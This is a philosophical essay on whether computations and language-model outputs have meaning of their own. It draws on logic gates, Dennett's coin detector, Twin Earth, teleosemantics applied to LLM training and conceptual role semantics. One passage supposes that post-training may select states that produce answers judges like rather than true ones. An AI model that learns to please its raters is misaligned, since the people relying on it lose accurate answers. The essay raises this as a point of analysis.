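Egan seems right that we can explain the arm's movements this way, but the causal facts don't quite settle whether to call the computation AND or OR. "The arm moves only if both sides are touched" describes the same behaviour as "The arm stays still if at least one side is untouched". The first suggests AND and the second suggests OR. To choose between them, we have to decide whether touching counts as '1'. Shagrir has to make the same decision, because if a low voltage represents touch, a high voltage represents its absence.

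That decision doesn't affect when each output occurs. In the second version, the output is low when both sides are touched, whatever we call the gate. So a signal could have a definite connection with something in the world even if there were no fact about whether the device that produced it was computing AND or OR.

### Does a wall run a word processor?

The gates allow only a few readings, but Putnam and Searle each argued that a physical process allows far more. In 1988, Putnam argued that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton", meaning every machine that a finite machine table can describe. Searle said in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the structure of the program. If they are right, every wall is also running the waterworks model, and saying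 that a chip runs that model doesn't distinguish it from a wall.

Block's counting machine, for example, goes through three states in turn and then starts again. If a wall's molecules are in a different arrangement every second, we can call these arrangements w1, w2, w3 and so on. We can then define the machine's "first state" as w1 or w4 or w7, its "second state" as w2 or w5 or w8, and its "third state" as w3 or w6 or w9. By these definitions, the wall has gone through the machine's states in the right order. We could do the same for any other sequence of states.

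Chalmers replied that a machine running a program must match it in what would happen in other circumstances, as well as in what actually happened, and that the machine's causal structure has to ensure this. If the sensor had sent "open", the waterworks model would have produced a different report. The definitions for the wall cover only the arrangements that actually occurred. If someone had leaned on the wall, its molecules would have been in some other arrangement, and the definitions don't assign a state to that arrangement.

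I think this is a good answer to the claim about walls, but it doesn't remove the indeterminacy in the gates. Both groupings of the three-range gate work for every possible input, including inputs the gate never receives. Papayannopoulos and colleagues note that such cases satisfy Chalmers's extra conditions. They add that Chalmers accepts that some systems perform more than one computation and doesn't find this alarming.

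The problem with the wall also arises for interpretation. After a model has produced some numbers, we could write a token table that makes them spell "The valve is closed", whatever the numbers are. The sentence would then come entirely from the table. In the same way, a very simple machine can seem to solve a very hard problem if the interpretation already contains the solution. We could rule out tables written after seeing the output, but this wouldn't tell us which of two tables written beforehand is right.

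### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind goes further than Shagrir. In March 2026, in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, he argued that no physical process is a computation until someone interprets it. He starts with the usual definition of what it takes for a machine to carry out a computation. The machine goes from physical state p to p′ while the computation goes from abstract state A to A′, and a mapping f keeps the two in step:

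f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

For a gate, p might be "both inputs are at 7 volts" and A might be "1 and 1". Lerchner says that f has to be in the mind of a "mapmaker", someone who has concepts and decides which physical states stand for them, because the machine contains only voltages.

Lerchner accepts that a transistor can settle at 5 volts without anyone's help, but he denies that this makes the voltage a '1'. He also says that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that the computation ignores only because the mapmaker treats both voltages as the same symbol. But the computation also ignores the change because the next gate will normally respond to both voltages in the same way, whether or not anyone is interpreting the circuit.

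Lerchner argues against the claim that running the right program could make a computer conscious. If his argument works, a model's words also have only derived meaning. He adds that the mapmaker must be conscious, because he thinks concepts come from experience. The gate example doesn't support this requirement. It suggests that something outside a gate may have to determine which reading applies, but that could be the wiring or the history of a species, neither of which is conscious.

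Lerchner points out that the same sequence of voltages could be Beethoven's Fifth or a list of share prices. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, agree that nothing in the voltages favours either reading. But they think the circuit's causal structure doesn't depend on what anyone calls the voltages. If we set a wire to a new voltage, other things in the circuit change regardless of the labels.

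Under one proposed test, a property belongs to the system itself only if it survives any renaming of the system's states that leaves its behaviour unchanged. Similarly, a triangle on a graph keeps the same angles if we swap the names of the axes. A logic gate's particular pattern of inputs and outputs passes this test, but being an AND gate does not, because swapping the names '1' and '0' makes it an OR gate.

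Groupings are a harder case. Ma and Kanai admit that a scientist has to choose where a system ends, how to divide up its possible states and which changes to try. But they say these choices lead to predictions that may fail, so the choices can be wrong in a way that labels can't. Once the scientist has made them, the system's behaviour can determine the right level of detail. One measure they mention is effective information, which is roughly how much a system's response reveals about the state we put it in.

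We can try a simple version of this on the three-range gate by setting every combination of inputs equally often. If we keep the three ranges separate, there are nine combinations. One gives a low output, one gives a high output and seven give a middle output, so the output carries about 0.99 bits of information. Under either two-range grouping, there are four combinations, three of which give the same output, so the output carries about 0.81 bits. Keeping the three ranges separate therefore scores higher on this measure, which would mean that the gate by itself is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate. A different measure could give a different answer, as Ma and Kanai acknowledge.

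Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, side with Lerchner. They argue that when an electrical gate and a water gate perform the same computation, the gates share an abstract type, and someone has to decide which physical systems belong to it. Facts about the mechanism can narrow the type, but a mapmaker is still needed. I don't find this convincing, because being triangular is also an abstract type, and things were triangular before anyone classified them. Their claim that people choose where a system begins and ends is more convincing, and Ma and Kanai accept it.

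The two sides also disagree about sensors. Bishop and Nasuto use Lerchner's account against the robot reply to the Chinese room. They think that connecting a computer to the world only gives it more symbols that depend on a mapmaker, because an engineer has to calibrate the converter that turns a sensor's voltage into digits. Someone at the waterworks did decide which voltage would produce the word "closed". But as Ma and Kanai point out, a decision like this affects what the system does next, unlike a label added afterwards. If the engineer had set up the converter the other way round, the model would output "The valve is closed" while water was running through the pipe, even if no one was there to read it.

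## Does a device's state change its meaning when the device gets a new job?

If the engineer at the waterworks sets up the converter the wrong way round, the report "The valve is closed" is an error. Yet all the parts are obeying the laws of physics, and the report follows the signal as reliably as it would with the right settings. The report can be wrong only if there is something it is *supposed* to match. The device's job is an obvious candidate for what determines this. If so, giving a device a new job could change what its states mean without changing anything inside it.

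### A coin detector in Panama

In the 1980s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described an American soft-drink machine with a part that tests coins. He called this part a "two-bitser", after an old name for a US quarter. A quarter normally puts the two-bitser into a physical state called Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Sometimes a metal slug puts it into Q too, and sometimes the machine rejects a good quarter.

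We count both as mistakes, but nothing in the mechanism makes them so. Any disc with the right weight, thickness, diameter and material will produce Q, so we could equally call the two-bitser a reliable detector of such discs. According to Dennett, it is a detector of *quarters* only because the people who design, own and use it want it to be.

Suppose someone ships the two-bitser to Panama. From 1966 to 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines couldn't tell the two coins apart. The two-bitser responds to every coin as it did before, but if its new owner wants only quarter-balboas, accepting a US quarter now counts as an error, and accepting a quarter-balboa no longer does.

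| What goes into the slot | Response in both countries | In the US | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | accepts | correct | error |
| Quarter-balboa | accepts | error | correct |
| Slug of the right size and weight | accepts | error | error |

The hard case is the first balboa the two-bitser accepts, on its first day in the new job. It has spent ten years accepting quarters, and perhaps its counter still shows 1,435,792. Is it detecting a balboa correctly or mistaking it for a quarter?

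Dennett, like the philosopher Ruth Millikan, asks whether anyone selected the device for its ability to detect balboas. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the two-bitser for that ability, its first acceptance in Panama is correct, even if nobody remembered to reset the counter. If it went to Panama by mistake, its first acceptance there means nothing. Later ones can mean "quarter-balboa" once the people in charge notice what the device can do and start using it for that.

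So the meaning can change in a single day, and an engineer who took the device apart would find no trace of the change. The device could be physically identical to a detector that the Panamanian government had ordered new.

### Are people any different?

Dennett expected his opponents to agree with all of this. When he brought up vending machines while discussing how a state can misrepresent something, Fodor told him they were irrelevant because artefacts have only derived meaning. Searle also drew a sharp line between people and such machines, as did Fred Dretske, who wanted to explain content in terms of information. They held that there is a fact about what a person's thought means, regardless of how anyone interprets it.

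Dennett thinks the test for the two-bitser applies to people too. He asks you to imagine building a robot to carry and protect the capsule you sleep in until the year 2401. You can't steer it while you're asleep, so it has to find energy, make plans, learn from its errors and deal with rival robots. If artefacts have only derived meaning, the robot's plans get all their meaning from its job of protecting you. But according to the biologist Richard Dawkins, natural selection built us as machines for preserving genes. If the robot's origin makes its meaning derived, so does ours.

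The argument works against anyone who says that machines lack original meaning simply because something designed them, but less well against someone who says that human designers differ from natural selection. The franchise holder has thoughts about balboas and can assign the detector a job, while natural selection has no thoughts to pass on. Dennett accepts this and concludes that our meaning comes from a process that doesn't think, and that there is sometimes no deeper fact about what we mean. Dretske used the same difference to separate functions that people assign from functions that arise naturally.

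Dretske allowed that an artefact could acquire original meaning by learning, although it couldn't have any when it was built. Fodor objected that this requires the learning period to end sharply, because a state can have a fixed meaning, and so be wrong, only after that period is over. This is a serious problem for an animal, but a language model's learning does have something like a sharp end, when its developers stop training and freeze the weights.

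Dretske's account also rules out unlearned content. Dennett finds this hard to believe, and gives the example of a newly hatched cuckoo, which looks for other eggs in the nest and rolls them over the edge. The chick hasn't learned to do this, but the behaviour has a clear purpose.

### A traveller to Twin Earth

Putnam's (1973) Twin Earth raises a similar problem about words. Twin Earth is a duplicate of Earth, except that the liquid called "water" there is XYZ, short for a long chemical formula. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same there as at home, and would correct themselves when they discovered XYZ. Externalists take such cases to show that thoughts, as well as words, depend on the environment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*.

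Putnam's two speakers each stay on their own planet, so we have to move one of them to get a case closer to the two-bitser. Richardson's *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory* traces such cases to a 1988 paper by Tyler Burge. In the usual version, someone moves a man called Oscar from Earth to Twin Earth without his noticing. PhilPapers' *externalism and slow switching* reports the common judgement that his word "water" still refers to H2O just after the move, so he is wrong if he points to a lake there and says "That's water". Externalists often add that his word will come to refer to XYZ over time, and then the same remark about the same lake will be right.

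Philosophers disagree about whether Oscar keeps his old concept after he acquires a new one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, the default interpretation is that the new concept replaces the old one. Burge, Paul Boghossian and others prefer to say that Oscar has both, even if he can't tell them apart.

A "slow" change could take weeks or decades, and we could measure it by Oscar's encounters with the liquid or his conversations with the neighbours instead of by time. The meaning of the two-bitser's state can change at once because a new owner selects the device. Nobody selects Oscar for anything, so he is more like the two-bitser that went to Panama by mistake.

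Oscar also can't detect the change by thinking about it. If the new concept has replaced the old one, he can't say what he was thinking about back on Earth, even though he has forgotten nothing. Boghossian used this to question whether externalists can explain how people know their own thoughts. If Boghossian is right about people, we shouldn't expect to settle what a machine's states mean by asking the machine.

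### What a state is for

The test for the two-bitser relies on *proper function*, which is what a thing was selected or designed to do. Teleosemantic theories explain content by proper function. They developed partly because a state can't simply mean whatever causes it. If it did, Q would mean "quarter or slug" as soon as a slug caused it, and the two-bitser could never be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recounts Fodor's argument that causes alone are not enough to fix content.

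Functions allow for error because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping helped past animals survive and so explains why there are still hearts. That makes pumping the heart's function, even in a heart that has stopped. In the same way, a signal from a frog's eye can have the function of indicating flies because signals like it led earlier frogs to food. When someone tosses a lead pellet and the frog swallows it, the signal has misrepresented the pellet as a fly.

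The signal, however, also correlates with small dark moving spots. If its function is to indicate those, the signal was correct and the mistake came later in the frog's brain. Dennett discusses a similar case. Many animals have special machinery for detecting patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that, before there were buildings, almost the only thing that looked like this was another animal facing you. The machinery might therefore indicate "vertical symmetry" or "someone is looking at you". Dennett favours the second because it explains why the machinery is there, but he doesn't think any stricter rule settles the matter.

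A state inside the model at the waterworks could likewise have the function of indicating either that the *text* reads "closed" or that the *valve* is closed. If the sensor sticks on "closed" while the valve is open, a state with the first function is still correct, but one with the second is wrong.

Teleosemantic theories also imply that the philosopher Donald Davidson's "Swampman", a duplicate of a person that forms by chance like the brain in Block's example, has no functions because it has no history. Many people find this hard to accept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* notes that the philosopher Nicholas Shea does accept it, at least to the extent that such a creature would not have settled content straight away. It also points out that language models didn't evolve, so a theory that relies only on evolution will struggle to explain how they represent anything. For teleosemantics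 to cover models, training has to count as selection.

### What does training select for?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a device's state changes its meaning when the device gets a new job. They set two conditions for a model's internal state to be about something in the world without anyone having to interpret it. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps indirectly, and a process of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

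They think the first condition is easy to meet. People who deal with the world wrote the training text, so it carries information about uranium and rainstorms even if the model has only processed words. Most people who talk about uranium also have only indirect links to it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because the first stage of training rewards only predicting text. For each token, developers typically measure the error as −log P(next token | earlier tokens). If the next word is "closed", the error is about 0.69 when the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 when it gave 0.9. Nothing in this calculation refers to a valve. A critic can therefore say that prediction is the only function training selects for, and that the model's states are only about patterns in text.

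Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that predicting text is only the *proximate* function, and that a state can also have an *ultimate* function, which it performs by helping with prediction. People can describe a shut valve in many ways. A network that represents the situation can predict all these descriptions with fewer resources than one that memorises each wording. So training may keep a state because it tracks the situation.

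Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Researchers later found patterns inside it that corresponded to whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed the pattern for one square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The patterns evidently help produce the predictions, so it is reasonable to say that training kept them because they tracked the board.

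But Othello is an unusually favourable case. The moves determine the position, so the model would do just as well with records of games a computer had made up. The experiment is good evidence that a state can track the position a text describes, but it doesn't show that the state can track whether anyone ever played the game, which is the kind of difference that separates the plant from the simulator. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that prediction may be enough in limited areas, such as games with strict rules.

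They have more confidence in post-training. Suppose the judges who rank a model's answers always prefer the more accurate ones. The internal states that help produce accurate answers then persist because they carry information about the world. Their success depends on what is true of the world as well as on which word comes next. On this account, a model can still make things up, just as a heart whose function is to pump can fail to pump.

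The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that post-training is relatively marginal. Models already have most of their impressive abilities before it starts, so it would be odd if they had no content until post-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate. Very simple organisms can have states that are about something, and an impressive system could lack such states. This reply is fair because the theory was never meant to explain ability.

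A more serious difficulty is that training rewards the answers judges approve of, whether or not they are true. If all the judges share a false belief about valves, training will strengthen the false answer. Perhaps the function of the selected states is to produce what judges *like*. Wojciech Kryszak makes a related point about an ordinary automatic controller that regulates a machine, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper. People also tune these controllers and judge whether the result is a success, so how is a language model different?

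Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that there is little difference in kind, because they don't think that having content requires a mind or any understanding. The answer about the judges depends on how they worked. Certain states survived because they led to accurate answers if the judges checked the facts, or to confident-sounding ones if the judges chose by tone. So a model's states might have the function of tracking the truth when the topic is chemistry, but only of pleasing people when it is plumbing.

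The selected states may not match human concepts either. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that some of the states' content is "alien". For example, training might have kept a single state that covers shut valves, blocked roads and cancelled meetings, because all three lead to similar text.

### Frozen weights in a new job

In the valve example, the engineers connected a finished model to the sensor line without changing its weights. Nobody had trained it to report on this particular waterworks. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a different answer for this case from the one the two-bitser example suggests.

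They discuss SayCan, a robotic system in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps and separate software moves the robot. The developers didn't retrain the language model on the robot's successes and failures. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the *model's* states are about. By the same reasoning, connecting a frozen model to a sensor adds nothing either. (They say that newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics are different, because training links what the system sees to what it does, and some states survive because they lead to successful actions.)

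Nobody altered the two-bitser when it went to Panama, though, and it still acquired a new function. Both answers can be right if they are about different functions. Training selects states inside the model, and the functions those states acquire stay with the model wherever it is deployed. An owner selects a whole device for a job, which gives it a function only where it has that job. We don't need this distinction for the two-bitser, because only one of its states matters. A language model has a great many states, and its owners usually choose it without knowing what any of them do.

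Suppose the engineers tried several models and kept this one because its reports matched the state of the valves. In that case they selected the whole arrangement of sensor, software and model to report on the plant. Training could then explain why "closed" is about being shut, while the engineers' choice explains why this report is about the valve at the other end of the line. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether content in such systems belongs to the base model, to the software around it or to a series of steps over time. They suggest that different parts may get their content from different histories.

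This has the strange result that states in two identical models can have different functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine one model that goes through text prediction and post-training, and another that goes through text prediction alone but happens to end up with the same weights. Any state that got its function from post-training in the first model would lack that function in the second. Yet the two models would give the same answers to everything, and nobody could discover the difference by examining the files.

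They add that if a model got its weights entirely by chance, even brief further training would start to give its states functions. This training might barely change the weights, since such a model already gives the preferred answers. But the franchise holder also gives the two-bitser a new function by choosing it, without altering it. Anyone who accepts the Panamanian case therefore can't object that a procedure with so little effect is unable to make a state meaningful.

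Learning within a conversation is a less clear case. An operator might give the model ten past readings, each with a note of what the crew found, and the model might interpret the eleventh correctly. The examples change the numbers the model computes but not its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a theory on which the model in effect works out the task from the examples and searches for a way to do it well. If that is right, something like selection takes place inside the conversation, and success depends on real valves. But the model could also just be following a pattern in the text, without any process that keeps what works and discards what doesn't. Either way, none of this carries over to a new conversation.

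Retraining on data from use is more straightforward, but the result depends on the data. If the company keeps a year of reports along with the crews' findings, and retrains the model to favour reports that were right, states will survive because they matched the plant's valves, which gives them a new proper function. If the company retrains the model on its own past reports without the findings, it mostly strengthens whatever the model was already likely to say.

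A frozen model therefore can't go through a slow switch as Oscar does. Its weights stay the same no matter how many reports it produces in a new place. Any gradual change in the meaning of its reports would have to come from the people around it, as they came to rely on it for something new.

### The plant and the simulator

In case (a), the waterworks engineers selected the arrangement to report on the plant's valve. The report "The valve is closed" is true if that valve is closed, and false if the sensor sticks while the valve is open.

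In case (b), the plant's real valve is open, and the report can be read in three ways. On the proper-function account, any of the three can be right, depending on how the simulator came to be there.

- An instructor may have chosen the model to describe a simulated plant for training exercises. The report is then about the simulated valve, and it is true.
- A technician may have connected the plant's reporting system to the simulator by accident. The system's job is still to report on the plant, so the report is about the real valve, and it is false.
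- Someone may have left a copy running on the simulator for no purpose. Its report is then not about any particular valve, like the first coin that the two-bitser accepts after going to Panama by mistake.

The account is less definite about the trainee who doesn't know about the simulator. The instructor selected the model to describe the simulation, but the trainee relies on it to describe the plant. Dennett and Millikan's test favours the instructor's purpose because the instructor selected the model, but it doesn't explain why the purposes of the person who set up the system should outweigh those of the person who uses it.

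All of this is externalist, since the text, weights and computation are the same in every version of the case. An internalist might reply that some of the report's content also stays the same, because "closed" has to do with being shut in every version. But on the proper-function account, even that content comes from the training the copies share.

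## Can relations among words give them meaning?

On the proper-function account, "closed" has to do with being shut because of how training selected the model's states. Other philosophers look for content in how "closed" connects with "valve", "open", "flow" and all the other words. Anyone with a copy of the weights could examine these connections today, and they are the same at the waterworks and in the simulator. If they are enough to give words meaning, a model's words mean the same thing wherever people use the model.

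### Meaning as a role in thinking

*Conceptual role semantics* is the theory that the meaning of a word or thought is the part it plays in someone's thinking. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, includes its part in perception and decision-making. He counts what a thought would have led to in other circumstances as well as what it did lead to. He leaves out effects that have nothing to do with meaning, such as any benefit happy thoughts may have for the immune system.

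The theory works well for words that people can define only in terms of one another. Physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them, because every definition of one uses others from the group. The theory also explains why modern scientists have to learn some old vocabulary to understand the eighteenth-century theory of phlogiston. No word in modern physics has the role that "principle" had in phlogiston theory.

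Gilbert Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, distinguishes using symbols to calculate from using them to communicate. Someone adding up a column of figures isn't normally telling anybody anything. Harman thinks that content comes from the first kind of use, and that words get their meaning from the thoughts they can express. He assigns roles to concepts rather than to whole thoughts. For example, you have probably never wondered whether you have bathed in Coca-Cola, so your belief that you haven't has played no role in your life, but its content is clear from the concepts in it.

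Some concepts depend more on perception than others. What green things look like matters to the concept of green, but so does inference, since green fruit may be unripe and a spot that is red can't also be green. "Because" may depend on inference alone. For logical words, Harman can state the role exactly. A concept C means "and" if it combines two thoughts, P and Q, into a third, C(P, Q), and the thinker finds these steps immediate and obvious:

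- from P and Q to C(P, Q)
- from C(P, Q) to P, and from C(P, Q) to Q

For N to play the role of "not", N(P) must be obviously inconsistent with P, and anything else obviously inconsistent with P must immediately imply N(P). The same must hold with P and N(P) exchanged.

For most words, nobody has a list like this. Fodor and Ernest Lepore pointed out that someone may infer "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake" for reasons that have nothing to do with rattling things or snakes in general. If that inference is part of what "snake" means, perhaps every inference is, and then no two people mean the same thing by any word. This problem is easy to see in language models, because post-training adjusts weights that affect almost every word. If every connection counted, "valve" would get a new meaning each time developers trained the model further. Block suggests counting only the basic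 connections that explain the others, or settling for similar rather than identical meanings. He admits that the theory's supporters haven't agreed on which connections count, and calls it more of a framework than a theory.

### Does the role include the valve?

Twin Earth is a problem for anyone who thinks a word's role is entirely inside the head, because "water" has the same inner role on both planets but refers to different substances. Block describes a *two-factor* theory that deals with this by dividing meaning into an inner role and a link to the world. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have different inner roles but the same link, since Superman is Clark Kent. "Water is greenish" has the same inner role on Earth and Twin Earth but a different link.

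Harman preferred a single role that extends into the world and includes things in the past and future. He put "nonsolipsistic" in brackets because he thought it was redundant, since any proper account of a role has to mention the world. Rapaport takes the opposite position in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*. For him, the meaning of an expression is its role in the complete system of expressions, and this is all a theory of understanding needs.

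The theory's supporters disagree about the valve. On Rapaport's version, the report has the same meaning at the waterworks and in the simulator. On the two-factor theory, one part of the meaning is the same and the other can differ. On Harman's version, the role itself can differ, because a real valve is part of it at the waterworks.

### Stamps and letters

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the theory to argue that models already have some meaning. They begin with cases in which meaning does not depend on reference. The phrase "aphid-sized accordion" refers to nothing, but readers can understand it. A treaty stays in force even if someone burns the paper it is written on.

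Their main example is the postage stamp. A typical stamp is a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps out of glass or make them bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use scents. You can't have considered all of these when you learned the word, but you can still recognise them as stamps, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. When credit cards introduced a new way to pay, nobody had to relearn what a stamp was.

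Piantadosi and Hill say that a model has acquired part of the role of the concept "stamp" once it assigns a high probability to people affixing stamps to letters for delivery. We can find out how much of that role it has acquired only by examining how its internal states relate to one another. Its design, its training data and the task of predicting text don't determine the answer, so "it only predicts the next word" is not an argument against its words having meaning.

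They also explain that text might be enough to learn from because people's concepts shaped it. A learner may be able to work backwards from the text to those concepts, as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, did something comparable. It was never shown a zinc ion, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

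On this account, much of a word's meaning does not depend on deployment, because the same weights produce "so there is no flow" after "The valve is closed" wherever people use the model.

Piantadosi and Hill also give reference a place in meaning, as an optional part of a word's role that matters for some concepts and not for others. People had a meaningful concept of water before they knew it was H2O, and that discovery enriched the concept. Piantadosi and Hill would likewise expect a camera to enrich the concepts a model already has.

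### The octopus

Bender and Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate, which is always about something outside language, such as a window or a bank account. They write this as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent a speaker can use it to convey. On their view, a system trained only on text gets the expressions without the intents.

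In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but its reply, "Cool idea, great job!", satisfies her because B often said that. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it a similar question.

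A current chatbot would give sensible advice about the sticks. This is evidence against Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained only on text would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies. It doesn't refute their main claim, though, because developers also train chatbots on people's judgements, and often on images. Bender and Koller accept that a system can learn some meaning when its training includes more than text.

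They also accept that the line is hard to draw. They say that a model trained only on Java programs cannot learn what the programs do when run. But published Java code includes tests that pair inputs with the correct outputs. They reply that a model could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them as tests.

Piantadosi and Hill answer that the octopus is missing only part of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. People who don't know that water is H2O can't pick it out by its chemistry either, but their word "water" still means something. Piantadosi and Hill add that Bender and Koller assume, without arguing for it, that reference is the key to meaning. That seems fair, since Bender and Koller's definition of meaning includes the link to things outside language. But an older argument holds that relations among words leave something out.

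### Swapping everything at once

Suppose a waterworks contains only a valve, a pump and a tank. The valve is closed, the tank is full, and the pump feeds the tank. Nothing else is closed or full, and nothing else feeds anything.

We can assign each thing a stand-in. The pump stands in for the valve, the tank for the pump, and the valve for the tank. On the swapped reading, every word refers to the stand-ins for the things it normally refers to.

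| Words | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the valve" | the valve | the pump |
| "the pump" | the pump | the tank |
| "the tank" | the tank | the valve |
| "is closed" | true of the valve | true of the pump |
| "is full" | true of the tank | true of the valve |
| "feeds" | links pump to tank | links tank to valve |

"The valve is closed" is true on both readings. On the swapped reading, "the valve" refers to the pump, and "is closed" is true of the pump. "The tank is closed" is false on both readings, because on the swapped reading "the tank" refers to the valve, and "is closed" is not true of the valve. "The pump feeds the tank" is also true on both.

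This substitution works for any number of things. Suppose s(x) is the stand-in for x, and different things have different stand-ins. Then x is closed exactly when s(x) is the stand-in for a closed thing. Since "and", "not" and "every" also keep their usual meanings, every sentence keeps its truth value and every good inference stays good.

Opening the valve doesn't distinguish the two readings. We can define the swapped "is closed" as true of a thing whenever the thing it stands in for is closed. The pump stands in for the valve, so the pump stops being "closed" when someone opens the valve, and "The valve is closed" becomes false on both readings at once.

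In Putnam's best-known version, as PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains, the word "cat" might apply to cherries if all the other words changed their reference to match. Putnam wanted to discredit metaphysical realism, a view on which even a theory that passes every possible test could be false. He didn't believe that reference was so loose. His swap leaves every word where it was, whereas swapping two entries in a model's token table would change the words on the operator's screen.

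The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had raised a related problem in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell. If we know only that certain things stand in *some* relation with a particular pattern, we know almost nothing about them except how many there must be. A coin, a key and a pen in a drawer fit the pattern of "feeds", because we can count the coin as linked to the key.

*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) argues that we can introduce a new name by its relations to words we already have, but only if those older words already refer to something. For example, a detective might say that Jack the Ripper did one thing and Jill the Slasher did another, and if two people fit the story, the names refer to them. If *all* words got their reference by fitting the whole story, countless ways of matching words to things would make the story true, and almost no consistent story could be false.

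When the waterworks sensor sticks, the model reports that the valve is closed although it is open. We could make this report true, along with everything else the model has written, by choosing the references of its words freely enough, but that would be absurd. Piantadosi and Hill say that the right relationships between concepts let you determine what they refer to, and the swap counts directly against that. It is less of a problem for a two-factor theory, which does not claim that the inner role determines the link to the world.

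### What rules out the swap?

As with Block's doubled numerals, the natural answer is to count links to perception and action, such as the signal from the valve. Correlation isn't enough, because on the swapped reading the pump is "closed" whenever the valve is closed, so the signal matches the pump's state just as well. But the valve, unlike the pump, *causes* the signal. Putnam would reply that we can reinterpret "causes" too. If we add "The valve causes the report" to the model's other sentences, it will also be true on the swapped reading.

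Lewis says that this misunderstands the proposal, which requires that the right causal link exist, not that a sentence about the link be true. He seems to be right, because the cable runs to the valve whatever anyone means by "runs". But then the report's meaning depends on the cable as well as the program, as in the robot reply to the Chinese room.

Lewis preferred a different answer, which he took from G. H. Merrill. Some groups of things belong together by nature, and others are arbitrary. The coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in one of his sentences, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe make up an object of sorts, but a poor candidate for a word to refer to. Silver things are a more natural group than metal things, and metal things are a more natural group than green things. Other things being equal, the right reading is the one that gives words the most natural referents overall. By this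 test, *shut* is a much better reading of "closed" than *stands in for something shut*.

Appealing to naturalness suits people who want a model's words to mean the same thing everywhere, because being shut is just as natural a property whether or not anyone has connected a sensor. But if two towns have identical valves, neither valve is a more natural referent, so naturalness can't determine which one the report is about, as the cable can.

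### Following the rules for "and"

Even logical words may not get their meaning from their relations to other words. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue mainly from intentions, but they also discuss the word "and". They grant that a model might follow the usual rules for "and" but deny that it would mean "and". The rules are templates with blanks for sentences, and the same pattern fits an AND gate, whose values could stand for on and off or bright and dim. They say that "and" means conjunction only if what fills the blanks can be true or false, and they think a model's sentences can't be.

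We can test this with a panel of three lamps, wired so that the third is lit exactly when the other two are both lit. If we count a lit lamp as an accepted sentence, the panel follows Harman's rules. But the third lamp doesn't mean "the first and the second", so Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the pattern alone isn't enough for meaning. Harman needn't object, since his definition applies to a concept that combines *thoughts*.

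However, the rules narrow down the possible meanings more than a gate does. Exchanging '1' and '0' turns an AND gate into an OR gate. The same exchange for sentences would make each simple sentence mean its opposite, and "and" mean "or". "The valve is closed and the pump is off" would then mean that the valve is open or the pump is on. Harman's rules allow the step from this to "The valve is closed", which would now mean that the valve is open. That doesn't follow, since perhaps only the pump is on. The rules therefore exclude this reading if they take a thinker from accepted sentences to other accepted sentences, which is how *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* describes the role of AND.

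It isn't obvious what would count as acceptance in a language model. Harman, prompted by Scott Soames, notes that his own rules don't fit a thinker who accepts whatever is probable enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and two independent sentences each have a probability of 0.92. The thinker accepts each sentence but not their conjunction, which has a probability of about 0.85 (0.92 × 0.92). To show that a model follows the rules, a researcher would first have to find something in the model that functions as acceptance.

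The objection also depends on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument. If "The valve is closed" has content for some other reason, then the word that joins it to "the pump is off" can mean "and". They have shown that a model's meaning can't start with "and", but this is no separate reason to think its sentences are meaningless.

### What models learn from text

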